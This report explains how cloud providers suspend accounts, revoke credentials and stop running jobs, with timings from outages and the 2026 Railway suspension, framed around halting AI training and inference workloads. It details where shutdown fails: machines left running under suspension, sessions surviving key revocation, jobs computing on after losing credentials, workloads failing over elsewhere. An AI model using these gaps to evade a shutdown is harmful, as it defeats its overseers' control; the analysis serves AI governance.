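# How Cloud Providers Suspend Customer Workloads and How Fast They Can Act

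## What a cloud provider controls while a customer's job is running

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networks over the internet. The provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft (which runs Azure), owns the machines and the data centers that house them, and customers pay for what they use. AI developers are among the heaviest users because a large model needs thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often rent computing power because a data center with tens of thousands of AI chips takes a very large upfront investment.

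A cloud provider sometimes has to stop what a customer is running because the customer has stopped paying, a thief is mining cryptocurrency on a hijacked account, a court has ordered it, or an AI system is doing harm. Stopping one small web server is easy, but a job spread over thousands of machines is harder to stop because the customer keeps saved copies of its work and runs software that restarts the job when something fails. Providers have several tools for this, and each one acts on a different part of the job.

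### From the account down to the power supply

Suppose an AI developer runs a training job and an inference service at one provider. In the training job, several thousand GPUs work together for weeks to adjust a single model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves). The inference service runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Both depend on the same layers.

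The top level is the customer account, which owns everything else and receives the bill. AWS calls it an account, Google Cloud a project and Azure a subscription. Below it are credentials, the passwords, keys and short-lived tokens that people or programs use to prove they may act for the account. The training job uses credentials to read its data and save its progress, but revoking them does not switch off its GPUs.

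The next component is the scheduler, software such as Kubernetes or Slurm that assigns work to machines. According to Google Cloud, the scheduler in its managed Kubernetes service decides what runs on every machine in the cluster and manages each workload from start to finish. If a machine in the training job fails, the scheduler typically restarts the job on a replacement. It also keeps a set number of copies of the inference service running. Customers normally want this automatic recovery, but it gets in the way of anyone trying to shut the job down.

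A customer's job runs on instances, which can be virtual machines or bare-metal instances. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that software presents as a complete computer. A bare-metal instance is the whole server, with none of the provider's virtualization software between the customer and the hardware.

A model's weights are kept in storage and, while a training job or inference service is running, in GPU memory. The training job periodically saves a checkpoint to storage, containing the weights and the training state it needs to resume. The inference service reads finished weights from storage when it starts. Once an inference server has loaded the weights into GPU memory, it can usually keep answering requests without reading the stored copy again, so locking the storage may leave the service running. Electricity is the lowest layer the provider controls, and cutting it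 erases the copy in GPU memory.

### Why a running job outlives the system that manages it

Cloud engineers divide a provider's services into a control plane and a data plane. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the control plane handles every request to create, describe, change, list or delete a resource, such as launching a machine or creating a storage bucket. The data plane does the resource's work, such as running the machine, reading and writing to its disk, or fetching a stored file. Azure separates the two by address. According to Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane*, every management request goes to one central service, while data plane requests go to addresses specific to each resource. The credentials layer also has a control plane, which in AWS's *Appendix A* includes actions such as creating a role or changing a password.

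Control planes are complicated. To launch one machine, AWS has to find a physical server with room, attach a network interface, prepare a disk, generate credentials and apply firewall rules. Data planes are simpler and fail less often, so providers build them to keep working from their last known state when the control plane breaks. AWS's *Static stability* describes this design in detail. Once launched, a machine can keep running, and even reboot, without the control plane. The aim is to keep a fault in the management software from taking down a customer's servers, such as a hospital's.

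An order to stop a machine is a control-plane request, so it fails when the control plane is down, even though the customer's job can keep running.

The October 2025 outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region left running machines unaffected but kept AWS's management system from changing the state of some of them, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The trigger was a fault in the address records of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS systems rely. The system that manages the physical servers holds a lease on each one and must renew it every few minutes. Renewals began failing at 11:48 p.m., and servers whose leases lapsed could not process changes of state for the machines on them. AWS had restored every lease by 5:28 a.m. By that account, an order to terminate a machine on one of those servers would have had to wait, in some cases for several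 hours. Staff could presumably still have cut a server's network or power, since neither requires a lease.

Google had a milder case in May 2025, when a faulty configuration change left many Spot VMs (cheap machines that Google may reclaim at short notice) stuck halfway through termination. The backlog slowed every request to create, modify or delete a machine in two US regions. *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) reports that at the peak, the median request time rose from seconds to minutes, and the slowest requests went from taking minutes to taking hours. Running machines were not affected. Kubernetes, which manages workloads across machines, behaves in the same way. According to the project's guide *Troubleshooting Clusters*, nobody can stop, update or start a workload through Kubernetes while its central server is down.

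Static stability has limits, and a long control-plane failure can stop some workloads, though no one can choose which. During the AWS outage, some clusters of Redshift, the company's data-warehouse service, became unavailable because their credentials expired and could not be renewed. Automated software then tried to replace the machines, could not launch new ones, and left the clusters stuck. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that in September 2026 some of Azure's network gateways failed when they could not fetch their configuration from the control plane. A fault low enough in the system hits the control and data planes together. In August 2026, fiber maintenance congested the network between Google's data centers in Oregon, and both management requests and ordinary traffic failed for 2 hours and 22 minutes, Google Cloud (2026) reported.

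### Pausing, suspending, terminating, deleting

Pausing a job freezes it and keeps the contents of its memory, so it can continue from the same point. Suspension usually applies to the customer's account. The customer loses access and in most cases its machines stop, but the provider keeps the data and can reverse the decision. Terminating a machine shuts it down for good and releases the hardware. Deleting removes the data.

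Cloud providers use inconsistent terms for stopping and pausing machines, which can mislead readers. On Google Cloud, a stopped machine shows the state TERMINATED, and its owner can start it again, according to Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*. In AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, "terminated" means permanently deleted. On Azure, a "stopped" machine still occupies hardware and costs money, while a "deallocated" one has released the hardware, according to Microsoft. Google uses "suspend" for pausing a machine, while AWS calls it hibernation, as does Microsoft in *Hibernation for Azure virtual machines*.

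| Provider's word | What happens to the machine | Can the customer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend (Google Cloud) | Memory goes to disk, machine turns off | Yes, for up to 60 days |
| Hibernate (AWS, Azure) | Memory goes to disk, machine turns off | Yes |
| Stop (AWS, Google Cloud) | Memory is lost, network disks remain | Yes, but programs start afresh |
| Stopped (Azure) | Machine is off, hardware stays reserved | Yes, but programs start afresh |
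| Deallocate (Azure) | Machine is off, hardware goes back to the pool | Yes, if hardware is free |
| Terminate (AWS) | Machine is gone, and by default its main disk | No |
| Delete (Google Cloud) | Machine and attached resources are gone | No |

The first row mostly does not apply to large AI jobs. Google does not allow suspension of any machine with a GPU or a TPU, Google's own AI chip. Google Cloud notes that machines with more than 208 GB of memory cannot be suspended either, which would rule out most AI servers anyway. A machine with a TPU also cannot be stopped, only reset or deleted. In practice, a developer pauses a training run by having the program save a checkpoint and exit.

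Whether a stop is reversible therefore depends mainly on the checkpoint. Termination cannot be undone, but a developer whose checkpoints survive can rent new machines and resume, losing only the work since the last save. An inference service loses almost nothing, because its weights do not change while it runs. Terminating an AWS machine deletes its main disk by default but keeps its other network disks, so weights stored on those remain available. Deleting the stored weights can make the loss permanent, though many services have a soft-delete period during which the data can be restored.

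A customer whose machine is stopped may not be able to get its hardware back. When a customer of the European provider IONOS stops a GPU machine, its GPUs return to the common pool, and a later restart can fail if other customers have taken them, according to IONOS's *Features and Benefits*. Hyperstack's *VM States and Billing* says that the GPU cloud keeps hardware reserved for machines in its "shutoff" state and continues to charge for it. If a provider mistakenly suspends a customer with thousands of GPUs and rents those GPUs to others, it can lift the suspension quickly but still be unable to return the GPUs.

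### What the provider can switch off and what the developer can

The cloud provider and the AI developer are usually different companies, but Google is both. Heim and colleagues point out that other leading developers run their own data centers or have close partnerships with the largest cloud providers, the hyperscalers. When the provider and developer are separate companies, each has controls that the other lacks.

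| Layer | AI developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Can close its own | Can suspend or close it |
| Credentials | Can revoke those it issued | Can block any that its own systems check |
| Scheduler | Can cancel a job and its restarts | Directly, only if it runs the scheduler as a service |
| Instance | Can stop or terminate it | Can stop or terminate it |
| Stored weights | Can delete or lock them | Can block or delete copies on its own storage |
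| Weights in GPU memory | Can end the program that holds them | Usually only by stopping the machine |
| Power | No control | Can cut it, where it runs the building |

The developer has finer control than the provider because it can withdraw one model, refuse one user or end one experiment and leave the rest alone. A provider mostly sees machines. Heim and colleagues judge that billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to tell training from inference and to measure how much computation a job has used. To find out what data a model trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data. Their examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider can certainly do that by shutting off the machines, but this would also stop everything else the customer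 is running on them.

Controlling management requests is also not enough to control what software does. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that prevents anyone from deleting a database but does not stop a user from emptying it with ordinary queries. For the same reason, freezing an account's ability to launch or change machines does not by itself affect programs that are already running.

A developer usually depends on the provider even to stop its own job. During the October 2025 outage, many AWS customers could not sign in to the management console for about an hour and a half, and they could not open support cases for almost three hours. A developer with a runaway job that night might have had to log in to the machines directly, if it still could, and kill the programs by hand.

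### The six stages of a stop

"How fast can a provider stop a job?" has no single answer until one says where the clock starts and what counts as stopped. Six stages cover the whole interval:

1. Detect: a monitoring system or a person notices something wrong and raises an alarm.
2. Decide: someone with the authority, or a rule written beforehand, settles that the workload must stop and by which tool.
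3. Issue: staff or software send the command, and the control plane accepts it.
4. Propagate: the change reaches every system that has to enforce it.
5. Stop: the programs end and the GPUs go idle.
6. Confirm: somebody checks that no copy of the workload is still running anywhere.

The time to stop runs from the alarm in stage one to the end of stage six. A single tool's documentation generally covers only stages three to five, and often for only one machine.

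A provider may have trouble confirming that a workload has stopped. Microsoft describes the power state that Azure displays as a machine's last known state, and in rare cases the query returns no state at all, so the console may lag behind the hardware. Workloads can also restart in another location after losing power. When an external power failure hit one of Google's three London zones in October 2026, the workloads there went down, and many then shifted to other zones and regions, as their owners had intended (Google Cloud, 2026). An operator who had cut the power deliberately to stop one of the workloads that moved would have had to look for it elsewhere.

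Providers rarely publish how long they take to stop a customer's workload, but they do publish timings for their own faults, which can be divided into the same stages. In Google's incident of May 2025, engineers took far longer to decide on a fix than to carry it out. They were alerted 45 minutes after the trouble started and began to reverse the faulty change 6 hours and 21 minutes later. The reversal took 26 minutes, and response times returned to normal about 80 minutes after that.

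Microsoft had a similar incident on 2 February 2026, when one of its own recurring jobs wrongly blocked access to storage that virtual machines need, and requests to create or manage machines failed in many regions. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's final account, monitoring detected the first failures at 18:29 UTC, and engineers found and disabled the job at 21:18, nearly three hours later. The preliminary version in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) gives a start time of 19:46, which would make the response about half as long.

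Neither case directly shows how long a customer's job would keep running after the provider decided to stop it. The engineers at Google and Microsoft had to find an unknown cause, while a provider suspending a particular account already knows what to stop. But the engineers didn't need to ask a lawyer before switching off their own company's faulty software, and suspending a customer may require legal review.

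## Suspending a whole account, project or subscription

A provider suspends a customer by changing the status of the customer's account, project or subscription. The provider's systems then refuse the customer's requests. Staff do not have to find the machines running the customer's workloads. At Google Cloud and Azure, the status change also shuts those machines down. At AWS, it locks the customer out, but the evidence on whether running machines stop is mixed.

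### What stops and what becomes unreachable

When Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down the project's workloads, cuts off its users' access, and emails the owners to explain how to appeal. Google can also suspend a billing account, which pays for one or more projects, and this suspends every resource attached to the account. If Google suspends one person's access to Google Cloud, or disables their entire Google account, their projects are affected only if nobody else owns them. Locking out a single employee of an AI developer would therefore normally leave the training job running.

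If a developer keeps its training job and its inference service in separate Google Cloud projects, Google can suspend one without suspending the other.

Azure calls the equivalent state "disabled". According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, Azure deallocates the subscription's virtual machines, frees their temporary network addresses, makes storage read-only and disables other services. The customer can still list and delete its resources but cannot create, change or start anything. When the subscription is reactivated, a developer's GPUs may no longer be available, as after any deallocation, and its machines may have new addresses, which breaks any software that uses the old ones. Because storage remains readable while the subscription is disabled, a developer could presumably still copy its weights out and load them at another provider.

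Customers also cannot stop their own machines once a subscription is disabled. In the forum thread *Is virtual machine really really deallocated?*, an Azure customer who had probably passed a spending limit saw a machine listed as stopped on one page and deallocated on another. The customer could not send a second stop command because Azure refused all changes to the subscription. Less than 24 hours later, every machine showed as deallocated.

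AWS defines a suspended account as one that is unusable because AWS has restricted access to it. The holder can only see billing information and contact Support. An AWS blog post describes the resources in such accounts as "isolated", which could mean that they are shut down or only disconnected.

In the AWS customer forum thread *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, David C, apparently answering for AWS, wrote that when an account is suspended, all the customer's requests to AWS services fail and the customer cannot reach its data or running machines, but AWS does not immediately terminate those machines and usage charges continue. This is a forum reply, not official documentation, so it is weak evidence of what AWS does in every case.

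Customer reports don't show whether suspension turns machines off or leaves them running but unreachable. In *[URGENT] AWS Account Blocked for 6+ Days*, a customer reported that all its machines were down after AWS partly blocked an account with a leaked key. In *AWS account suspended after security case escalation* (2026), another reported that a suspension had taken hospital software offline. AWS writes that services "reactivate" once a customer pays its overdue bill, which suggests that suspension turns at least some of them off.

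The difference matters a lot for a training job, which can run for days without anyone logging in. A provider that wanted to stop one would be unwise to rely on an AWS-style suspension alone. If the machines kept running, the customer could not delete them while the account was suspended, and AWS support staff could not delete them on the customer's behalf.

| | Google Cloud, suspended project | Azure, disabled subscription | AWS, suspended account |
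|---|---|---|---|
| Running machines | Shut down | Off, hardware released | Unreachable, possibly still running |
| Stored data | Out of the customer's reach | Read-only | Out of the customer's reach |
| What the customer can still do | Appeal | List and delete resources, read stored data | See bills, contact Support |

When a customer buys Google Cloud through a reseller, the reseller can suspend the customer's sub-account. According to Google Cloud, the customer then cannot create new virtual machines but can still use and modify existing ones. This much milder form of suspension would keep a job from expanding onto new machines but would not stop it.

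### Policy violations, unpaid bills and closure by the owner

The reason for a suspension affects how much warning the customer gets and how easily it can get back in.

For a policy violation, Google generally expects the project's owner to fix the problem and suspends the project if the owner does not. AWS opens a support case that sets out what the customer must do. In the hospital software case, AWS opened a case in May 2026 because a third party might have got into the account. The customer missed the case, and AWS suspended the account on 18 June, at least 18 days after opening it. The customer then had no estimate of when the security team would finish its review.

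Unpaid bills lead to suspension more gradually. An Azure subscription with an overdue bill first becomes "past due", but everything still works. Microsoft disables it later. The exception is subscriptions that run on free credit, which Microsoft disables when the customer reaches the spending limit.

A customer can usually reverse a billing suspension by paying. AWS usually restores services within a few minutes of a card payment, but it can take up to 24 hours. Reactivation on Azure can also take up to 24 hours, after which most resources resume automatically. Google warns that customers may have to restart some services by hand. A customer that does not pay eventually loses the account. AWS, for example, closes it 30 days after the suspension.

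Owners can also shut down their own accounts, the only type of shutdown for which the providers publish times. At Azure, an owner who cancels a subscription with running resources must tick a box to turn them off. According to Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription*, the cancellation can take up to 10 minutes to appear in the management portal. Azure then deallocates the machines as it does in a disabled subscription.

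A company with many AWS accounts can close one with a software command. AWS's *CloseAccount* gives a time of a few minutes for the process, which runs in the background. The command can report success before the account has closed, so whoever sent it has to check the account's status afterwards. But according to AWS's general guide, closure can take several hours to reach every region and service, so "closed" on the status page is weak evidence that everything has stopped everywhere.

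Closing accounts is also a poor emergency tool for a large company. In any 30 days, AWS lets an organization close up to 250 member accounts or 20 percent of the total, whichever is higher, but never more than 1,000. A company with 2,000 accounts could close only 400 in that time. It cannot close its main account until it has closed all the others.

After an AWS account closes, logs the customer set up in CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, can keep recording, which might help someone check for leftover activity. According to the University of Illinois' staff guidance, *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Closing an Account*, services that were running before the closure resume if AWS reopens the account within 90 days.

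Until September 2026, AWS's software interface labeled both closed and suspended accounts "SUSPENDED". In older records, that label doesn't show whether AWS acted against the customer or the customer closed the account.

### Google's suspension of Railway

The best public record of a large suspension comes from the mistaken suspension of Railway, a company that runs other people's software so that developers do not have to manage servers. Railway has more than three million users, who host about 10 million services, databases and other components on it, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). It rents machines from Google Cloud and AWS and owns other servers, which it calls Railway Metal. The Stack (2026) reported that Railway was spending about $2 million a month with Google.

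On 19 May 2026 an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's production account, along with many other customers' accounts. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's own timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Monitoring detects failures and alerts the engineers on call |
| 22:11 | The dashboard returns errors and users cannot log in |
| 22:19 | Engineers identify the suspension as the cause |
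| 22:22 | Railway files a top-priority ticket with Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores account access, with every instance stopped and the disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Workloads at AWS and on Railway's own servers start to become unreachable |
| 23:09 | The first disk comes back |
| 23:54 | The last disks are ready |
| 01:30 | Instances begin to recover |
| 01:38 | Network traffic resumes |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that its dashboard, logins and API work |
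| 06:14 | Railway moves from repair to monitoring |
| 07:58 | Railway declares the incident resolved |

Railway puts the outage at about eight hours, counting from 22:20 to 06:14.

The report gives 22:20 as the time Google suspended the account, but that is ten minutes after Railway's first alert and one minute after its engineers had identified the suspension as the cause. Khanduri and De Arkland do not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps 22:20 is when some record at Google changed, or perhaps it is a mistake. Angelo Saraceno, a Railway engineer, told The Register that the company noticed a problem even earlier, at around 22:00 (Sharwood, 2026, *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*).

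The suspension lasted nine minutes if counted from 22:20, as TechRadar does, or at least 19 minutes if counted from the first alert.

It also means nobody outside Google can work out exactly how fast the machines stopped. The dashboard failed within a minute of the first alert, and when Railway's staff regained access 19 minutes after that alert, every instance had stopped. The shutdown therefore took minutes, but the report does not give the number of machines, and a hosting company's web servers may shut down differently from a cluster of several thousand GPUs.

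Saraceno said that the company's resources looked to Railway's staff as if someone had deleted them. Google later explained that the suspension had made them invisible. A customer in that position can't confirm whether its own job has stopped, so the provider has to check.

### Why the restart took hours

Google restored Railway's access seven minutes after the ticket. The first disk took another 40 minutes to come back, the last disks 85 minutes, and network traffic a little over three hours. Railway's dashboard, logins and API were all working about five and a half hours after access returned.

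Restoring the account did not restore its disks, instances or networking, which each needed a separate recovery. All the disks were ready well over an hour before the network was. When Khanduri and De Arkland published the report, they were still waiting to hear whether the network delay was Google's fault.

Some of the delay came from Railway's side. It held back customers' new deployments so that the queue would not overload its systems. GitHub, the code-hosting service many Railway users log in through, then began limiting Railway's requests, because Railway had lost its cached data and was sending far more than usual. Meanwhile, InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reported that users could not reach their own database backups because the dashboard and the API were both down.

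A provider deciding whether to suspend on thin evidence should therefore consider that the harm from a mistake can continue after the suspension is reversed. Railway's mistaken suspension lasted less than half an hour by any of these counts, but the outage lasted eight hours.

### What Google has said about the cause

Google had not publicly given a reason when InfoQ wrote about the case, and it did not answer The Stack's request for comment. TechRadar reported, without naming a source, that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected users that it might lock them out.

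Khanduri and De Arkland of Railway write instead that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand, because Google acted across its whole platform. Both versions could be true if Google warned some of the accounts but not Railway's, or if a warning went to an inbox that nobody read. Saraceno guessed that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. Railway runs code for three million users and could easily have had a miner among them, but there is no mention of one in these reports.

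### The workloads Google could not reach

Google's suspension stopped only the machines at Google. Railway's workloads at AWS and on its own servers kept running throughout.

They became unreachable because of how Railway had built its network. The servers that receive incoming traffic use a temporary copy of a routing table to decide where to send each request, and the system that refreshes those copies ran on Google Cloud. The copies began to expire at 22:35. Without them, the servers could not route requests, and visitors got "not found" errors for programs that were still running. According to another part of the report, the network kept working for an hour, so the copies may have expired at different times. At the worst point, nobody could reach any Railway workload in any region.

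Being unreachable is as bad as being off for a website, but it may make no difference to a training job. A job on Railway's own servers, with its data stored alongside it, would probably have kept computing all night while every visitor saw an error page. So a developer that trains with one provider and runs inference with another can lose either account and continue the work on the other, unless the two depend on each other, as parts of Railway's system did.

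Railway is removing the dependency on Google that gave the suspension its accidental reach, and is spreading its databases across AWS and its own servers. Khanduri and De Arkland write that if all of Railway's machines at one cloud provider disappear in future, the system will immediately move the lost workloads elsewhere. This is a sensible response to losing eight hours to someone else's mistake, but it also means that if Google ever had a good reason to suspend Railway, the same workloads could be running again at AWS shortly afterwards.

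## Revoking credentials and sessions, and how long the change takes to spread

Revoking credentials cuts off one person, program or stolen key and leaves the rest of the account working, whereas Google's suspension of Railway's account took down everything Railway ran at Google. Customers' own administrators do most of the revoking, and nearly all the published timings are for their changes. Providers rarely publish how quickly their internal blocks take effect, though a block presumably has to reach the same enforcement points as a customer's change.

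### Keys, session tokens, machine identities and signed links

A long-lived key works until someone disables or deletes it. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, an AWS access key has an identifier, which is not secret, and a secret part that AWS shows only when the customer creates the key. (IAM, or identity and access management, is the system that decides who may do what.) The customer's program signs each request with the secret part. AWS looks up the identifier, checks the signature and then checks what the key's owner may do.

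Forgotten keys pile up because they never expire. Truffle Security, a company that scans for leaked secrets, retested 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public places such as code histories and found that 88 percent still worked, according to ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed*. Of these, 526 belonged to root users, the owner-level logins of AWS accounts. Some of the working keys may be under AWS's automatic quarantine, which restricts a leaked key without disabling it.

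A session token is a temporary credential that a person or program gets in exchange for a key, password or other proof of identity. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* lists lifetimes of 15 minutes to 36 hours for these tokens. Many of them come from roles, which are sets of permissions that a user or program takes on temporarily. AWS says a role session lasts one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer allows it. The service that receives a token checks that it is genuine and has not expired, and does not need to see the original key.

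A machine identity belongs to a program instead of a person. Microsoft calls it a workload identity and notes that it cannot pass a multifactor login and that its secrets have to be stored somewhere. A training job normally uses one to obtain its session tokens. Azure also offers managed identities and handles their secrets itself.

A signed link is a web address that lets anyone who has it download a file without an account. Someone with access to the file creates the link with a signature and an expiry time, and the storage service checks both. AWS also checks whether the link's creator still has access to the file. On Azure, a link signed with the storage account's access key can keep working after its creator loses access. The usual way to cancel such a link early is to replace the key, which breaks everything else that uses the old key.

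### Why disabling a key leaves sessions open

If an administrator disables an access key, AWS refuses requests signed with it, including requests to start a new session. But a session already started with the key has its own credentials, and the service checks those instead. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that AWS cannot revoke a session token after issuing it.

AWS can still make the token useless because it checks a session's permissions at every request. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a rule to a role. The rule denies all requests from sessions that began before a cut-off time, which AWS sets about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the rule is still spreading. Later sessions work normally. The rule has no effect on long-lived keys, because a request signed with one carries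 no session start time to compare. If a thief has both a key and a token, the administrator has to deal with each separately.

AWS designed the button for revoking a role's active sessions to remove an intruder while letting legitimate users sign back in. It is a poor way to stop a workload, because a training job that can still assume its role can get a new session. To shut the job out, the administrator has to explicitly deny the role all actions, without limiting the denial to sessions that began before a certain time. AWS confirms that this covers both existing and new sessions. Removing the role's permissions may not be enough, because a storage bucket can have its own policy that grants the role access.

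Customers cannot change the permissions of the root user or of session tokens that the root user created directly. The owner of a leaked root key can delete the key but may have to wait for those tokens to expire.

### Eventual consistency

A large cloud checks permissions in many places, and checking one central list every time would be slow. Providers therefore accept a change in one place and copy it to the others, which keep applying the old rule until the copy arrives. Engineers call this eventual consistency. AWS attributes the delay to copying between servers, zones and regions, and to caching, in which a server reuses a recent answer until it expires.

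According to AWS, the IAM control plane shows a change immediately, but the systems that grant or refuse access take several seconds or longer to apply it. The management page can therefore mislead an administrator who has just disabled a credential. It shows that AWS has recorded the change, but checking whether AWS is enforcing it everywhere takes a separate test.

The copying can also break down while the checks keep working. In December 2023, AWS warned that changes to users, credentials, roles and policies were spreading more slowly than usual, while existing ones worked as before, according to IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). A stolen key revoked that morning would probably have kept working for longer than usual.

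### The documented delays

| System | Change | Documented delay | Token lifetime if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM | Change a policy or revoke a role's sessions | Several seconds to a few minutes | 1 hour by default for a role, up to 12 |
| Google Cloud IAM | Edit an allow or deny policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Not part of the propagation figures |
| Google Cloud IAM | Remove someone from a group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer | Not part of the propagation figures |
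| Microsoft Entra, participating services | Disable a user or revoke a user's sessions | Near real time, up to 15 minutes | Up to 28 hours |
| Microsoft Entra, participating services | Change an access policy or a group | Up to a day | Up to 28 hours |
| Microsoft Entra, other services | Disable a user | No early cut-off | 1 hour by default |

Administrators often manage access through groups, such as one for all the engineers on a project. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that adding someone to a group generally takes effect faster than removing them, and that changes to groups inside other groups take even longer. In an emergency, an administrator would do better to write a policy that directly denies the person access.

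Access tokens from Microsoft Entra, the identity service behind Azure and Microsoft 365, last an hour by default. A service that receives one has traditionally honored it until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the user in the meantime. Microsoft tried shorter-lived tokens but found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

Microsoft's answer was continuous access evaluation. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies participating services. The next time the user's software presents its token, the service finds the notice, refuses the request and sends the software back to Entra, which asks the user to sign in again. Because services no longer depend on expiry, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes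 are not necessarily good. If a notice failed to arrive, a 28-hour token could be misused for far longer than a one-hour token.

Changes to groups and access policies spread more slowly and can take up to a day, although Microsoft has cut the delay to two hours for some policy updates. Administrators who cannot wait can revoke the user's sessions by hand.

Microsoft first built early cut-off for its email, chat and document services, but for machine identities it works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's directory and office data. It does not cover managed identities at all, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that, where it applies, it cuts off access within a few minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90. But a training job on Azure reads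 its data from storage, not from Graph. If an administrator disabled the job's identity, the job could probably keep reading until its token expired, unless the administrator also removed its permissions at the storage service.

### What researchers have measured

Independent measurements are scarce. The one for AWS comes from the security researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that AWS kept accepting access keys for about four seconds after their owner deleted them, according to *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026). That was long enough for someone holding a deleted key to create new credentials, so an administrator who deletes a stolen key should wait a little and then check the account for credentials that nobody recognizes.

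Leon, of the security company Aikido, ran a more detailed test on Google API keys, which programs use to call services such as Maps and the AI model Gemini. In each of ten trials over two days, his team created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16.

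Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79 percent of requests in one trial and 5 percent in another. Success rates also varied by location. Over the whole window, the median was 22 percent for a machine in a Southeast Asian region and about 49 percent for machines in the eastern United States and western Europe. Leon could not explain the difference from outside Google. He notes that his request rate was modest, so the true worst-case delay may be longer.

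Google first told Leon that the delay was a known property of the system and would not be fixed. On 22 May 2026, it reopened his report as a top-priority bug. In the meantime, Leon advised allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of one of these keys to take effect.

Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner, with newer Gemini keys taking about a minute and keys for service accounts, which are Google's machine identities, taking about five seconds. So Google can revoke credentials quickly at its scale when it designs a credential type for that. A training job would normally use a service account, so the slow keys are a bigger problem for cutting off access to a hosted model than for cutting off a job on rented GPUs.

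*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be revoked, or in the process of being revoked, within 60 seconds of being found. By these measurements, AWS access keys and Google's service account keys could already meet this standard if someone deleted them as soon as they were found.

### What fast copying can do

Despite these delays, providers do not push every change everywhere at once, mainly because mistakes would spread just as fast. They normally release new software to one region at a time, so that a fault shows up while most customers are still on the old version.

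Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 happened because one kind of data skipped that process. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the fault was in Service Control, part of the system that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within its usage limits. Service Control runs separately in every region, but the policy records it reads are copied between regions almost instantly because usage limits apply worldwide.

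On 29 May, Google added a new usage check to Service Control and released it region by region, as usual. The release revealed no problem because the faulty code ran only when it received a certain kind of policy record. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone inserted such a record with some fields blank, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again, and requests to Google's services began to fail.

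Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Google had built in an off-switch for the new code, called a "red button", but it wasn't ready until about 25 minutes after the start. The rollout took until about 40 minutes, whereas the bad record had reached the same regions within seconds.

Recovery was slower in the large region in Iowa, where so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page depended on the same systems, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Google Workspace (2025) lists the disruption to Gmail, Google Drive and related services as lasting about five hours.

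The bad record dealt with usage limits, but a record that blocks a customer also has to reach every region. A malformed one could in principle crash whatever reads it, even if it concerned only one account. Google promised to copy global data in stages, whatever the business need for speed, so that there is time to catch problems. If that applies to blocks on customers, emergency revocations will get slower. Google could keep a faster path for them, but that path would carry the risk that staging is meant to remove.

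Google also promised to rebuild Service Control so that requests go through when one of its checks fails. This is a good idea for usage limits but a bad one for a check that enforces a block, since the blocked customer would get back in whenever the check failed. Rejecting requests when a check fails can also disrupt services. Google Cloud (2020) reported that errors in its IAM system disrupted multiple Google Cloud services in March 2020, in an incident lasting nearly 14 hours.

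### What keeps running after a revocation

Revocation blocks new requests to the provider. A program already running on a GPU can keep computing without making such requests, so revoking its credentials does not stop it directly.

A revocation may stop a training job indirectly, because the job's later requests to read data and save checkpoints fail. Depending on how the developer wrote the program, it might crash at the next read, retry for hours, or run to the end if it copied all its data to local disks beforehand.

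An inference service is likely to keep running longer, because it has already loaded its weights and its users typically sign in with credentials that the developer issued and the provider never checks. An engineer already logged in to one of the machines over an ordinary remote connection will usually stay logged in too, because the machine itself accepted the login.

Revocation prevents the holder from launching more machines, downloading stored weights or saving new checkpoints through the provider's services. This helps contain a job while somebody finds and stops the machines. But if an administrator blocks every credential before the machines are stopped, the developer's staff may lose the access they need to stop them.

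### A worked example

Suppose a thief has an engineer's AWS access key and a session token obtained by using that key to assume a role. The token has one hour left, and the thief has already used it to launch several GPU machines. An administrator notices and acts at minute 0.

| Time | Administrator disables the key only | Administrator disables the key and revokes the role's sessions |
|---|---|---|
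| Minute 0 | AWS records the change | AWS records both changes and sets the cut-off about 30 seconds ahead |
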